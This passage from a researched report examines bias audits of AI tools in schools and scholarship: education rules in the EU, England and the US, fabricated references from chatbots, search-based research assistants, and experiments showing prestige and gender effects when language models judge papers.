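Under another part of the guidance, which may be more useful to a sceptical buyer, suppliers should not exaggerate what their tools can do and should support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence". Chalkbeat found that MagicSchool's website promoted its assistant as "an unbiased tool" for decisions about restorative practices, an approach to discipline that focuses on repairing harm. A school in England could ask for the evidence behind such a claim.

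The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that classes several educational uses of AI as high-risk, including systems for deciding who is admitted, evaluating what students have learned, choosing the level of education they should receive and detecting cheating in tests. A company that supplies such a system will have to manage its risks, provide for human oversight and examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. In education, the company usually carries out the required conformity check itself, without an outside auditor.

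The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, the list may leave out some of the tools that auditors have criticised. It clearly covers programs that mark essays for a grade. But a tool that writes behaviour plans doesn't obviously evaluate learning or decide which education a pupil gets, and one that writes bedtime stories or reading passages is further from those uses. Such products could fall outside the high-risk duties even though their output reaches children.

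### Rules in the United States

*Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that the administration has withdrawn a document on AI bias along with more than 100 others. The description fits *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights issued in November 2024 and revised in January 2025. The withdrawal date is somewhat uncertain, because a copy archived in April 2026 already carried a notice that the department had rescinded the document.

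The guidance explained how existing civil-rights laws apply when a school uses AI. It gave examples of complaints that would probably lead the office to open an investigation. In one, a teacher runs book reports through an AI-writing detector that makes few errors on essays by native English speakers but many on essays by non-native speakers. The detector wrongly flags the only two English learners in the class. The teacher fails them both, and the principal trusts the detector over the student who objects. Liang and colleagues had found the same pattern of errors in real detectors.

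In another example, a school uses software to predict which students will misbehave again. The school trained it on its own disciplinary records, in which Black students received harsher punishments than others in similar situations. When parents complain that the software gives Black students high scores, the principal replies that it can't be biased because it never sees a student's race. The office would probably still have investigated. The experiments on dialect support the office's view, since models reacted to the way people wrote even when nobody mentioned race.

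To decide whether a school had discriminated, the office often asked whether the school had treated a student differently from a similar student of another race. If so, it asked whether the school had a legitimate reason, and whether that was the real reason. A paired-prompt test could show that a tool responds differently to similar students, but an investigator would still need to know what the school did with the output.

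*ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs* (Knott, 2026) reports that the US Department of Education announced on 3 December 2026 that it was rescinding 118 guidance documents, which it called "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary". Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote that the department would no longer treat them as its interpretation of the law or its enforcement policy. *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026) reports that the department wanted to reduce "federal micromanagement", while one expert expected the change to confuse schools.

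The AI document had never been binding, and the laws it explained remain in force. A final rule published earlier in the year, in July, probably matters more. In it, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than others, whatever its purpose. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department will now treat such a policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

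Most audits measure differences in output and can't show intent. A district that buys a detector without knowing that it wrongly flags English learners more often hasn't intended to harm them. Parents might still argue that the school has denied these pupils an equal part in lessons, which is how the withdrawn guidance approached the example. It is less clear how the department would treat a tool that writes a different plan because of a name, since the tool responds directly to the name but no one at the school chose that response.

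Federal policy meanwhile encourages schools to use AI. In April 2026 the US Department of Education finalized a grant priority that steers money towards AI projects. Bailey (2026) points out in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* that the priority is not a regulation or a mandate. It therefore can't oblige a company to test its product, which leaves much of the decision about testing to states and school districts.

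### A bias test as a condition of a contract

Knox (2026) argues in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* that school districts should refuse to buy AI for teaching, assessing or tracking children unless it has passed a bias test centred on the kinds of students whom digital tools have harmed before. In Knox's view, protecting pupils' privacy is not enough. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that companies are already under pressure on privacy and safety, and that Microsoft has made public commitments on both for its school products.

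The strongest reason for using contracts is that a large customer can demand to see a product's hidden instructions and to be told when its model changes, which an outside auditor usually can't find out. A contract can also cover a behaviour-plan generator that a law on high-risk systems might not cover. Testing before purchase could find a problem before it affects any pupil, whereas a complaint to a civil-rights office comes afterwards.

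Generating the plans is cheap, but the teachers' time needed to judge them is expensive, which is a serious objection to this kind of test. If two teachers each spend five minutes on every one of 400 plans, scoring one tool with one description of a pupil takes about 67 hours. Ten descriptions would take about 670 hours, and a new model could require another round of scoring. A small district could not do this for every product it buys, and a small company might struggle too, which would favour the largest suppliers. Districts could share one test and its cost. An AI judge could do some of the scoring, provided that teachers checked a sample from each group of pupils.

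A weak standard could be worse than none if it let a company advertise a pass. If a product passes whenever the test finds no statistically significant difference, the smallest test is the easiest to pass. With nine plans per group, a product with a true gap of half a standard deviation would pass more than four times in five. A better rule would require an equivalence test, which a product tested on a small sample would usually fail.

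Companies could also prepare for a known test. If a developer knew that the test compared the names Annie and Lakeesha, it could improve how the product handles those names and change nothing else. The testers would need to keep some names and tasks secret and change them regularly. They would also have to limit what they claim a pass shows, because a tool that writes fair behaviour plans may still mark essays unfairly.

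The English standards contain no agreed test of this kind, so a strict pass mark may be premature. A district could begin by requiring a company to hand over its own test data, give outside testers accounts, record which model produced each output and announce model changes in advance. Common Sense Media notes that administrators of Gemini for schools can already review transcripts of real conversations. They could use these to check whether similar requests about different pupils got equally useful answers, though they would have to protect pupils' privacy, and real requests rarely match as closely as those in an experiment.

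Contract conditions would not apply when a teacher pastes the same request into her personal ChatGPT account. Students and researchers also mostly use general chatbots, so districts would still need independent tests of products they never bought.

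## Checks of recommended scholars and references against databases

A chatbot's list of key papers on a topic can look equally convincing whether or not the papers exist, but an auditor can look each one up. Auditors usually ask a model for papers or experts many times, then look up every answer in a bibliographic database to check whether the paper or person exists, belongs to the right field and is already well known. The database record usually gives a scholar's country too, and auditors guess gender and ethnicity from the name. These checks can't establish whether a paper is good or whether its journal has since retracted it.

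### Matching answers to records

Exact matching would reject a real paper over a missing accent or comma, so auditors score how closely a reference matches the database record. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gives up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year, and counts a reference as real if it scores at least 80. The title points are proportional to the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If a model gives the right authors and year for a real paper but omits the subtitle, which makes up six of the title's 12 words, the title earns 30 points and the total is 70. The paper then counts as fabricated, even though a student would find it in seconds.

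People are harder to match than papers because they share names. If a model invents a physicist called Wei Wang, a database of several million scholars will almost certainly contain someone with that name, so the audit would find a false match. It will correctly find no match for an invented physicist with a rare Nepali surname, which would make the model look more accurate about Chinese scholars than about Nepali ones. Databases also sometimes merge several people with the same name into one record, which makes them look like a single, unusually productive scholar.

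Guessing scholars' gender adds another source of error. Programs usually rely on the first name, but Andrea is typically a man in Italy and a woman in Germany, and many Chinese names don't indicate gender when written in Latin letters. Suppose 20% of the scholars a model recommends are women, and the program misclassifies 5% of each sex. It will count 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%, or 23%, as women. If the error rate is the same across the whole field, a true gap of ten points between the model's list and the field would appear as nine. The problem is worse if the program errs more often on Asian names. A list with fewer Asian scholars than the field could then seem to have a different share of women even when the shares are equal.

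### What changes a list of scholars

Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked 43 models to recommend researchers in biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. Each prompt told the model that it was either a doctoral student seeking a supervisor or a director seeking to hire, in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa. The prompts were in English, German or Spanish, and asked for one, five or ten junior or senior professors in one of two subfields per discipline. They ran each of the 2,160 resulting prompts ten times on each model, for a total of 928,800 queries. About 86% of the responses were usable.

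The researchers looked up each name among 6.7 million scholars in the Semantic Scholar database. For the names they found, they checked the field, career stage and country. A scholar counted as junior if their first publication was at most ten years old, and as senior if it was at least 20 years old. Recommending someone who first published 15 years ago was therefore counted as an error whether the request was for junior or senior scholars. Many junior professors probably fall between the two cutoffs, so the audit may understate how well the models answered requests for them.

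To find out which settings mattered, Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues fitted a linear model for each measure, in which every setting adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

score = baseline + location + language + role + number of names + field + subfield + seniority + AI model + error

They then split up the variation in the scores. Let *SS* be the sum of squares that a factor accounts for, *df* its number of categories minus one, *SS*ₜₒₜ the total sum of squares and *MS* the average unexplained variation per degree of freedom. The factor's share is

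ω² = (*SS* − *df* × *MS*) / (*SS*ₜₒₜ + *MS*)

The subtraction removes the variation that a factor with no effect would appear to explain by chance. In an invented example, the total is 100, *MS* is 0.07 and location accounts for 24.3. With five countries, *df* is 4, so ω² is (24.3 − 0.28)/100.07, or 0.24. The AI model factor has 43 categories, so it would account for about 42 × 0.07, or 2.9, even if all the models were identical. Without the subtraction, the audit would overstate how much the choice of model matters.

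| Measure | Factor with the most influence | ω² |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is usable | AI model | 0.41 |
| Model refuses | AI model | 0.37 |
| Same names on repeated runs | AI model | 0.25 |
| Scholar is in the requested field | Number of names requested | 0.24 |
| Scholar is at the requested career stage | Career stage requested | 0.31 |
| Scholar works in the stated country | Stated country | 0.22 |
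| Variety of ethnicities in the list | Stated country | 0.24 |
| Variety of countries in the list | Stated country | 0.31 |
| Publication counts resemble the population's | Number of names requested | 0.43 |

Role and language had negligible effects on every measure. Students who asked in Spanish would get lists similar in quality and make-up to those for students who asked in English. But the effect size, ω², depends on the settings the researchers chose. All three languages have plenty of training text, and comparing English with Nepali might have given a different result. The linear model also leaves out interactions, so if Spanish helped only in requests about Ecuador, most of that effect would end up in the error term.

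The effect of location is also less surprising than it sounds, because the filled-in prompt reads roughly "You are a PhD student seeking an advisor in Japan", which most people would take as a request for supervisors who work in Japan. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues class location as part of who is asking, but note that it behaves more like part of the question. The lists for Japan had the least variety in ethnicity and country, but on that reading this is not a fault, because a good list of scholars in Japan will be mostly Japanese.

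The accuracy of the lists is a better reason for concern. The share of real scholars who worked in the right country was about 18 percentage points higher for Japan and 30 points lower for Ecuador than for Germany, so a student looking for a supervisor in Ecuador gets worse service. Part of the gap may be unavoidable because a small country may not have ten professors in a narrow subfield, but the model could then offer fewer names.

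Long lists were also less accurate. The share of scholars in the right field was about 42 percentage points lower when the model listed ten names instead of one. The model seems to give its most reliable names first and then pad the list. Field accuracy was lowest in physics, about 12 percentage points below biology. Longer lists did resemble the population more closely in gender, ethnicity and publications, but largely because a single name can't reflect a population's proportions.

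Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues measured popularity bias as the share of recommended scholars in the top third for publications and the share in the top third for citations. All the settings together explained only 15% of the variation in the publication share and 12% in the citation share. Prompts about Japan produced the most prominent scholars, possibly because databases merge people with similar romanised names. Larger models were more accurate, but their lists were not correspondingly more representative. All 43 models date from 2025 or earlier.

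### Remembering co-authors in different fields

Auditors can also test a model's recall of researchers by asking it to name their co-authors. In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) did this for 1,596 researchers in ten disciplines and eight world regions, half of them from the most-cited quarter and half from the least-cited quarter. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B, none of which could search the web. The score is the share of a researcher's known co-authors whose surnames the model produces.

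Checked against OpenAlex, a free index of publications, DeepSeek scored 0.70 for highly cited researchers and 0.35 for little-cited ones. Lenient matching accounts for much of both scores, since two surnames counted as the same if their spelling similarity exceeded 0.6, so Wang would match Yang. At a threshold of 0.9, the scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10. The ratio between them rose from two to more than three, which is good evidence that the models do recall prominent researchers better.

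Highly cited researchers tend to have more co-authors, so a guess is more likely to match one by luck, which inflates the measured gap. But Kalhor and Mashhadi also dropped answers in which the model gave no names or only unsupported ones. If these failures were more common for little-cited researchers, as seems likely, dropping them made the gap look smaller than it is.

Checked against OpenAlex, DeepSeek and Mixtral favoured highly cited researchers in all ten disciplines. Checked against Google Scholar, DeepSeek showed no significant difference in clinical medicine, and Mixtral's differences in clinical medicine, agriculture, biology and physics were only trends. Kalhor and Mashhadi read the result for clinical medicine as a sign of more equal representation. The evidence for that is weak, because the exception disappears with OpenAlex, and Llama had a significant gap in clinical medicine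 there too. Google Scholar lists about 15 co-authors per researcher and OpenAlex about 172, so the two databases provide very different lists of correct answers.

In the comparison with Google Scholar, DeepSeek's gap between highly cited and little-cited researchers in Sub-Saharan Africa was only a trend. The model may perform fairly well on the little-cited researchers or poorly on the highly cited ones. Either would narrow the gap, so an auditor should report both groups' scores as well as the difference.

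### References that do not exist

Naser asked ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, for papers on 101 topics. The test left out top models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. None of the ten had web search, so the test measured what they could reproduce from training. By Naser's count, 26.6% of the references in language technology and AI were fabricated, as were 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The rate varied more between models, from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

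Naser also reports that 74.1% of references were fabricated when the prompt asked for recent advances, and 55.0% when it asked for the most influential papers. Both figures are higher than the rate in any of the four fields, which would be impossible if the two breakdowns covered the same references. Only requests to recall papers from memory used these two wordings. The field rates appear to also include requests to choose five papers from a supplied list, which gave the model little opportunity to invent any.

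The totals fit this explanation. If all 29,028 fabricated references came from memory, where the average fabrication rate was about 65%, the models must have produced about 45,000 references that way. That is 7.4 for each of the 6,060 requests of this kind, close to the prompt's minimum of eight. If the mix was the same in each field, the fabrication rates from memory alone would be about 41% in language technology and AI and 77% in structural engineering. The doctoral student would face rates closer to these if he used such a model without search.

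However, the references that Naser counted as fabricated include many real papers cited with mistakes in the details, like the one with the missing subtitle. Of the references counted as fabricated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. A second model with web search checked 75 references from that range and found that 71 were real. Counting the whole range as real would lower the overall fabrication rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. Wrong titles still waste readers' time, but they are less serious than invented studies.

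Naser does not report the rates for each field at the lower threshold, where the gap between fields might be smaller. Naser suggests that models do better in AI because its papers are freely online and common in training text, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. But the databases may also be less complete for structural engineering, and a real paper missing from all three would count as fabricated. Checking a sample of unmatched references from each field by hand would distinguish between the two explanations.

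Within a field, models also invent more references on less familiar topics. Naser reports that Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. The rate also depends on the task. In *SurveyGen*, Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2025) had six models write whole literature reviews without search, and only 9% to 36% of the references were real.

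When a model is asked for references several times, real papers tend to recur more often than invented ones. In Naser's data, 88.9% of the references that a single model gave in at least two of three runs were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. When three or more models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. Some of this improvement may come from the supplied lists, which would make models agree on real papers. A student who kept only recurring papers would also probably lose the obscure ones, because models are most consistent about famous work.

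The confirmed references were well known. Their median citation count was between about 360 and 1,130, depending on the model, while typical papers in these fields have 50 to 100. This comparison overstates the bias, because half of the requests from memory asked for the most important and influential papers. A fairer baseline would be the papers that specialists name given the same request.

### Counting fabrications in published papers

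Many researchers check a chatbot's references before using them, so testing models can't show how many fabricated references end up in papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fabricated references among 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

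The researchers searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. That left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers looked for these remaining titles on Google Scholar and accepted a title if there was a clear match or if several papers had cited it.

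Some real references still fail such a search, because the work is obscure or the formatting is odd. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't call any single unmatched reference a fabrication. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and they used that period as the baseline for ordinary errors. In simplified form, if *u* is the unmatched rate in a given month, *u*₀ the earlier rate and *N* the number of references,

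estimated fabrications = (*u* − *u*₀) × *N*

On arXiv, the excess had reached 0.39% by August 2025. Applied to roughly 860,000 references, that rate gives the study's estimate of 3,353 fabrications for the month. The excess was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The four collections together had about 12,700 fabrications that month. Nearly two-thirds were from PubMed Central, whose count was evidently scaled up from the sample. Assuming the trends would continue to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabrications for 2025.

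The estimate therefore includes four months of projection, and it assumes that nothing other than AI made references harder to match after 2022. arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44), which is some evidence that AI is responsible. The estimate probably undercounts bad references, because the search accepts a real title even if the authors or year are wrong, and it misses real papers that do not support the claim they are cited for.

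The fabricated references were spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reviewer who checks two or three references per paper will therefore usually miss the fabricated ones. When bioRxiv preprints later appeared in PubMed Central, 85.3% of their fabricated references remained in the published version.

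### Why computer science does well in one test and badly in the other

Models fabricated the fewest references on language technology and AI in Naser's test, yet Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields. These results are compatible, because the rate in published papers depends on behaviour as well as on the model:

published rate = share of references taken from a chatbot × share of those that are fabricated × share of fabrications the authors miss

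A field where chatbots fabricate references twice as often can still publish fabricated references at half the rate if its researchers use chatbots less. Suppose AI researchers take 4% of their references from chatbots, 25% of those are fabricated, and the researchers miss half of the fabrications. Then 0.5% of their published references are fabricated. If structural engineers take only 1% from chatbots, 50% of those are fabricated, and the engineers also miss half, their rate is 0.25%.

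These numbers are invented, but heavier use is a plausible explanation, since AI-assisted writing is reportedly most common in the fields with the highest rates. Authors in some fields may also check their references more carefully than authors in others. The two studies also define fields and fabrications differently. Naser's topics cover only one part of computer science. A reference to a real paper could count as fabricated in either study if the title is badly garbled, but one with the wrong year and wrong authors would count as fabricated only in Naser's.

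Comparisons between the published fields also need care. Zhao and colleagues took social science from SSRN, computer science, mathematics and physics from arXiv, and medicine, biology and environmental science from PubMed Central. SSRN and arXiv are preprint servers, while most articles in PubMed Central have been peer reviewed. Computer science had a higher rate than mathematics or physics, and because all three came from arXiv, that difference is more informative than the one between social science and medicine.

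### Who gets the credit

Fabricated references often name real people. Zhao and colleagues linked the authors named in fabricated arXiv references to existing profiles where they could, and compared them with authors cited in real references from the same month and field. The authors credited with non-existent papers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations. The share with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher, which implies about 91% compared with about 84%.

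Part of this pattern could come from the matching. To separate people with the same name, the researchers accepted a match only if the citing paper was close to the person's own work, and someone with hundreds of papers is more likely to have written on a given topic. However, real references also favoured prominent authors more in papers with fabrications than in similar papers without them. The researchers suggest that chatbots supplied many of those real references too. Another possible explanation is that newcomers to a field cite its best-known names with or without a chatbot, since the people who cited fabrications had published much less than others.

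Experiments can avoid this problem by changing only the authors' names. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested four models on 660 papers from 22 fields. For each paper, the models received the abstract and a list of 20, 30 or 48 works the paper had cited, and had to choose the ten most relevant. The authors' names on the list were invented, and every work appeared under all-male names in some runs and all-female names in others.

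In the study by He, GPT-4o preferred male authors when one sex outnumbered the other. The study's bias score is the difference between the rates at which a model selects works under male and female names, divided by the sum of the two rates. Comparing men in the minority with women in the minority gave a score of 0.042, which means that GPT-4o chose works under male names about 9% more often. The score was 0.025 in the social sciences and about 0.05 in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku tended to favour whichever sex was in the majority. Telling the models to ignore gender helped little. Removing the names before the model sees the list would be more reliable, and a search for relevant papers rarely needs them.

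When half the works had male names and half had female names, none of the four models showed a significant preference. A simple preference for men should have appeared there too, so GPT-4o's behavior seems to depend on the make-up of the list. All four models are also several generations old.

Studies of open requests disagree more. Computer Weekly's *Can LLMs understand scientists?* describes an earlier audit in which Barolo, Espín-Noboa and colleagues asked open-weight models for physicists who had published in American Physical Society journals. The lists significantly under-represented Asian scientists and often reproduced existing biases against women. When the researchers asked for someone with a profile like a given physicist's, the models sometimes offered people who only had similar-looking names. But Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found no evidence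 that models over-recommended men, white scholars or people in developed countries.

Different baselines may explain much of this conflict. Tian and colleagues used citation counts and expert judgement to list 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI, then compared the models' choices with that list. Suppose women make up 30% of the researchers in a field but only 10% of its 50 most prominent scholars. If 12% of the scholars a model recommends are women, the model would seem to narrow the gender gap slightly when compared with the prominent scholars, but to greatly underrepresent women when compared with the whole field.

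The choice of topics also limits the result. Tian and colleagues first tried subjects such as AI in healthcare, but dropped them because most of the recommended papers were fake. They also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false. That rule removes less-known papers before the analysis, so the study is poor evidence about whether models favour famous work.

The evidence that models favour prominent researchers is stronger than the evidence that they widen gaps between men and women or between countries. But favouring prominent researchers can still affect those gaps. If the most-cited people in a field are mostly men at American universities, a model that recommends the most-cited people will recommend mostly men at American universities, even if gender and nationality have no direct effect on its choices.

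### Assistants that search

Many AI research assistants now search a database before they write. This makes invented papers less likely, but the answer depends on what the database contains and which results the tool keeps. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, examined Asta, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Asta searches about 108 million abstracts, but the full text of only about 12 million papers, all open access. It picks the 50 most relevant passages and writes a report from them.

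The researchers asked Asta ten questions about the study of science itself, such as how useful citation metrics are, and repeated them four days later. Three sources (the journals *Scientometrics* and *PLoS ONE*, and arXiv) supplied 29% of the references in the first round and 31% in the second. Some concentration is to be expected, because *Scientometrics* is the leading journal on several of these topics and would probably feature heavily in a human review too. In Ai2's data on all users' questions, the three most-cited sources account for only about 7% of roughly 4 million citations. The prominence of *PLoS ONE* and arXiv, which cover many subjects and are free to read, is stronger evidence that open access affects what Asta cites.

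The lists also changed between reports on the same question. For one question, only 13 of the 38 references in the first report appeared in the second, while for another, 21 of 22 did. A single report is therefore weak evidence that a tool ignores a particular author or country. In the first round, about a fifth of the references had more than 100 citations and about a tenth had none, so Asta doesn't cite only famous papers.

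Missing papers matter most in a systematic review, which is supposed to find every relevant study. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested Elicit, a commercial assistant, against four finished reviews. Elicit found an average of 39.5% of the relevant studies (its sensitivity), compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Of the results Elicit returned, 41.8% were relevant (its precision), compared with 7.55% for the original searches.

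For a review with 100 relevant studies, these averages would mean that Elicit returns 95 papers, about 40 of them relevant. The traditional search would find about 95 of the relevant studies, but someone would have to screen about 1,250 papers to identify them. A doctoral student who wants a quick introduction might prefer the short list. For a review team deciding whether a treatment works, missing 60 studies would be unacceptable. Elicit also found some relevant studies that the original searches had missed, so it can be useful as a supplement.

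Low sensitivity would make the review less precise but not biased if the 60 missing studies were a random selection. If they were mostly behind paywalls, the review would under-represent the fields, publishers and countries that rely on subscription journals. Lau and Golder's averages don't show which kind of study Elicit missed.

A 2026 scoping review, *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, gives a small example of how paywalls can exclude useful evidence. Elicit returned 20 papers about young people but lacked the full text of ten. Six of those ten looked relevant from their titles and abstracts, so a reviewer obtained and read them. None met all the criteria for direct evidence, but three were useful enough to keep as related evidence, and a team that read only the full texts available to Elicit would have missed them.

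An assistant that has only a paper's abstract may still cite the paper, but it can't see the details of the method or any results the abstract leaves out. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), who built a research agent, also list open-access limits among its constraints in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*. Models without search are affected too. In Naser's test, between 77% and 92% of their confirmed references were open access, compared with 50–55% of published papers in general.

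More thorough searching can recover much of what a simple search misses. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) built a tool that reads a whole draft, searches several databases and then follows the references in the papers it finds. They tested it on 250 computer science papers by checking how many of each paper's references it recovered. The share recovered rose from below 20% with a plain search to above 80%, but only in lists of up to 10,000 papers. The best version's top 100 results contained 22% of the references. Following references also favours papers that have already been cited, so a good but uncited paper would remain hard to find.

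The same study gives reasons to doubt that an author's reference list is the right baseline. Authors cited themselves or their direct co-authors in 5.1% of references, about 2.5 times the rate in the results of the strongest AI tools. An AI judge rated only 51% of the authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of those tools' choices. This second comparison favours the tools, because the judge rated papers the same way the tools ranked them, by comparing the draft with titles and abstracts. The judge would mark down a citation to software or a standard statistical method, which the authors may have had good reason to include. Still, an audit based on the authors' reference lists will wrongly penalise a tool for leaving out a paper they cited only because a colleague wrote it.

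## Experiments on AI judgements of research

Language models increasingly help judge papers as well as find them. In peer review, much of this use is informal. ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found in an anonymous survey that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban had used a model anyway, and that 36.5% of the others had used one in a forbidden way. Another conference, AAAI-26, added an official AI review, without a score, to each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

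Universities and funders use models as well. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade universities' research, and the results help decide who gets about £2 billion of public funding a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), the team that runs the next round. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) quotes an official at Research England, one of the funders, who called the REF "not the place to experiment" with AI. But universities choose which work to submit, and University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* describes a study whose lead author says that AI tools are already widely and quietly used. Local rules differ. For example, University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI to help with drafting and modelling submissions but not with decisions about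 research quality.

An AI tool rejected half of the proposals in a cybersecurity call funded by UK Research and Innovation before any person saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). The UK's metascience unit, a government team that studies how science works, wants AI-driven indicators of rigour and impact, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026).

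### The same paper under different authors

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, adapted the résumé experiment to scientific papers. They took ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), four in the physical sciences and three each in the biological and social sciences, and attributed them to invented authors, using 40 names that signalled gender and ethnicity. The affiliation was Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious public university in one of their states (Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus).

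GPT-4o mini played two roles. As a general editor, it scored each paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a specialist reviewer, given abstracts of recent PNAS articles in the field for context, it scored the paper again, wrote comments and said whether to reject it. It judged every combination of paper, name and university 50 times, and each paper 50 times with no author, producing 80,500 answers to each of five prompts.

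Papers from the less prestigious universities got quality scores about 1.0% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer, a difference of at most one point on a 100-point scale. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with 6.7%, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.045). The rate of rejection without review hardly changed. It was almost exactly 10%, as would happen if the model nearly always rejected the same one of the ten papers, regardless of who wrote it.

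The editor's scores were lower in all three areas, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. All three differences remained significant after the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. Howell and colleagues suggest that affiliation may matter most in biology, where research depends on expensive laboratories. They base this on a rise in biology rejections that was not quite significant, but the quality scores fit this explanation poorly because the gap was largest in the social sciences. With three or four papers per area, the differences between areas may only reflect the papers chosen.

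Gender and race had even smaller effects on their own, 0.3% or less on every outcome, and neither significantly changed the reviewer's rejections. Gender did interact with prestige. The gap in rejections between women and men was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and this difference remained significant after correction. Part of it came from women being rejected less often than men at Harvard and Stanford, so it was not simply a double penalty. The gap was not significant within either group of universities.

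Having a named author seemed to matter more than the author's university. The reviewer recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often for papers with a named author than for anonymous ones. But there were only 500 anonymous reviews, so the gap amounts to eight or nine rejections. If the gap is real, making papers anonymous would remove Harvard's advantage but also lead the model to recommend rejection more often for everyone, including authors at Bridgewater State.

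Howell and colleagues nevertheless recommend strict blinding, arguing that it is easier to enforce with a model, which has only the text it is given. But before they rewrote the titles and abstracts for their experiment, GPT-4o mini could identify who really wrote six of the ten papers, probably from preprints and press coverage. Deleting the author line is therefore not enough for work that has circulated online.

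### Weak CVs and famous names

*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) used stronger cues about authorship. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3, scored 500 abstracts in computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology. They gave each abstract 1 to 5 points on each of ten criteria, such as the clarity of the research question, first with only the author's name and then with an invented CV that was either impressive or weak. In another experiment, the models scored 1,000 abstracts without an author and again with a famous researcher listed as first author.

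Weak CVs changed the scores most consistently, and impressive ones had the least effect. The smallest model was generally the least affected. The pattern was similar across the five fields, except that fame mattered less in computer science.

Many abstracts already had full marks, so the researchers looked for increases among roughly the lowest-scoring tenth and for decreases among the highest-scoring abstracts. Selecting abstracts this way leads to regression to the mean. An abstract scores low partly because the original prompt happened to suit it badly, so almost any change to the prompt will tend to raise its score, while the highest scores will tend to fall. The detailed results therefore probably exaggerate the effects in the direction the researchers expected. The averages over all abstracts avoid this problem, but the study had no neutral CV to show how much a longer prompt alone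 changes the scores. The fame experiment also lacked a neutral comparison, because it compared a famous name with no name instead of with an unknown one.

### Do other models show a prestige effect?

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, found a strong preference for authors from highly ranked institutions, and smaller gender effects in several models. The biases were clearer in "soft" ratings, which average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model gives a paper a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, but these probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1 when the affiliation changes. It will most often answer 6 in both cases, but the soft rating falls from 6.4 to 6.1.

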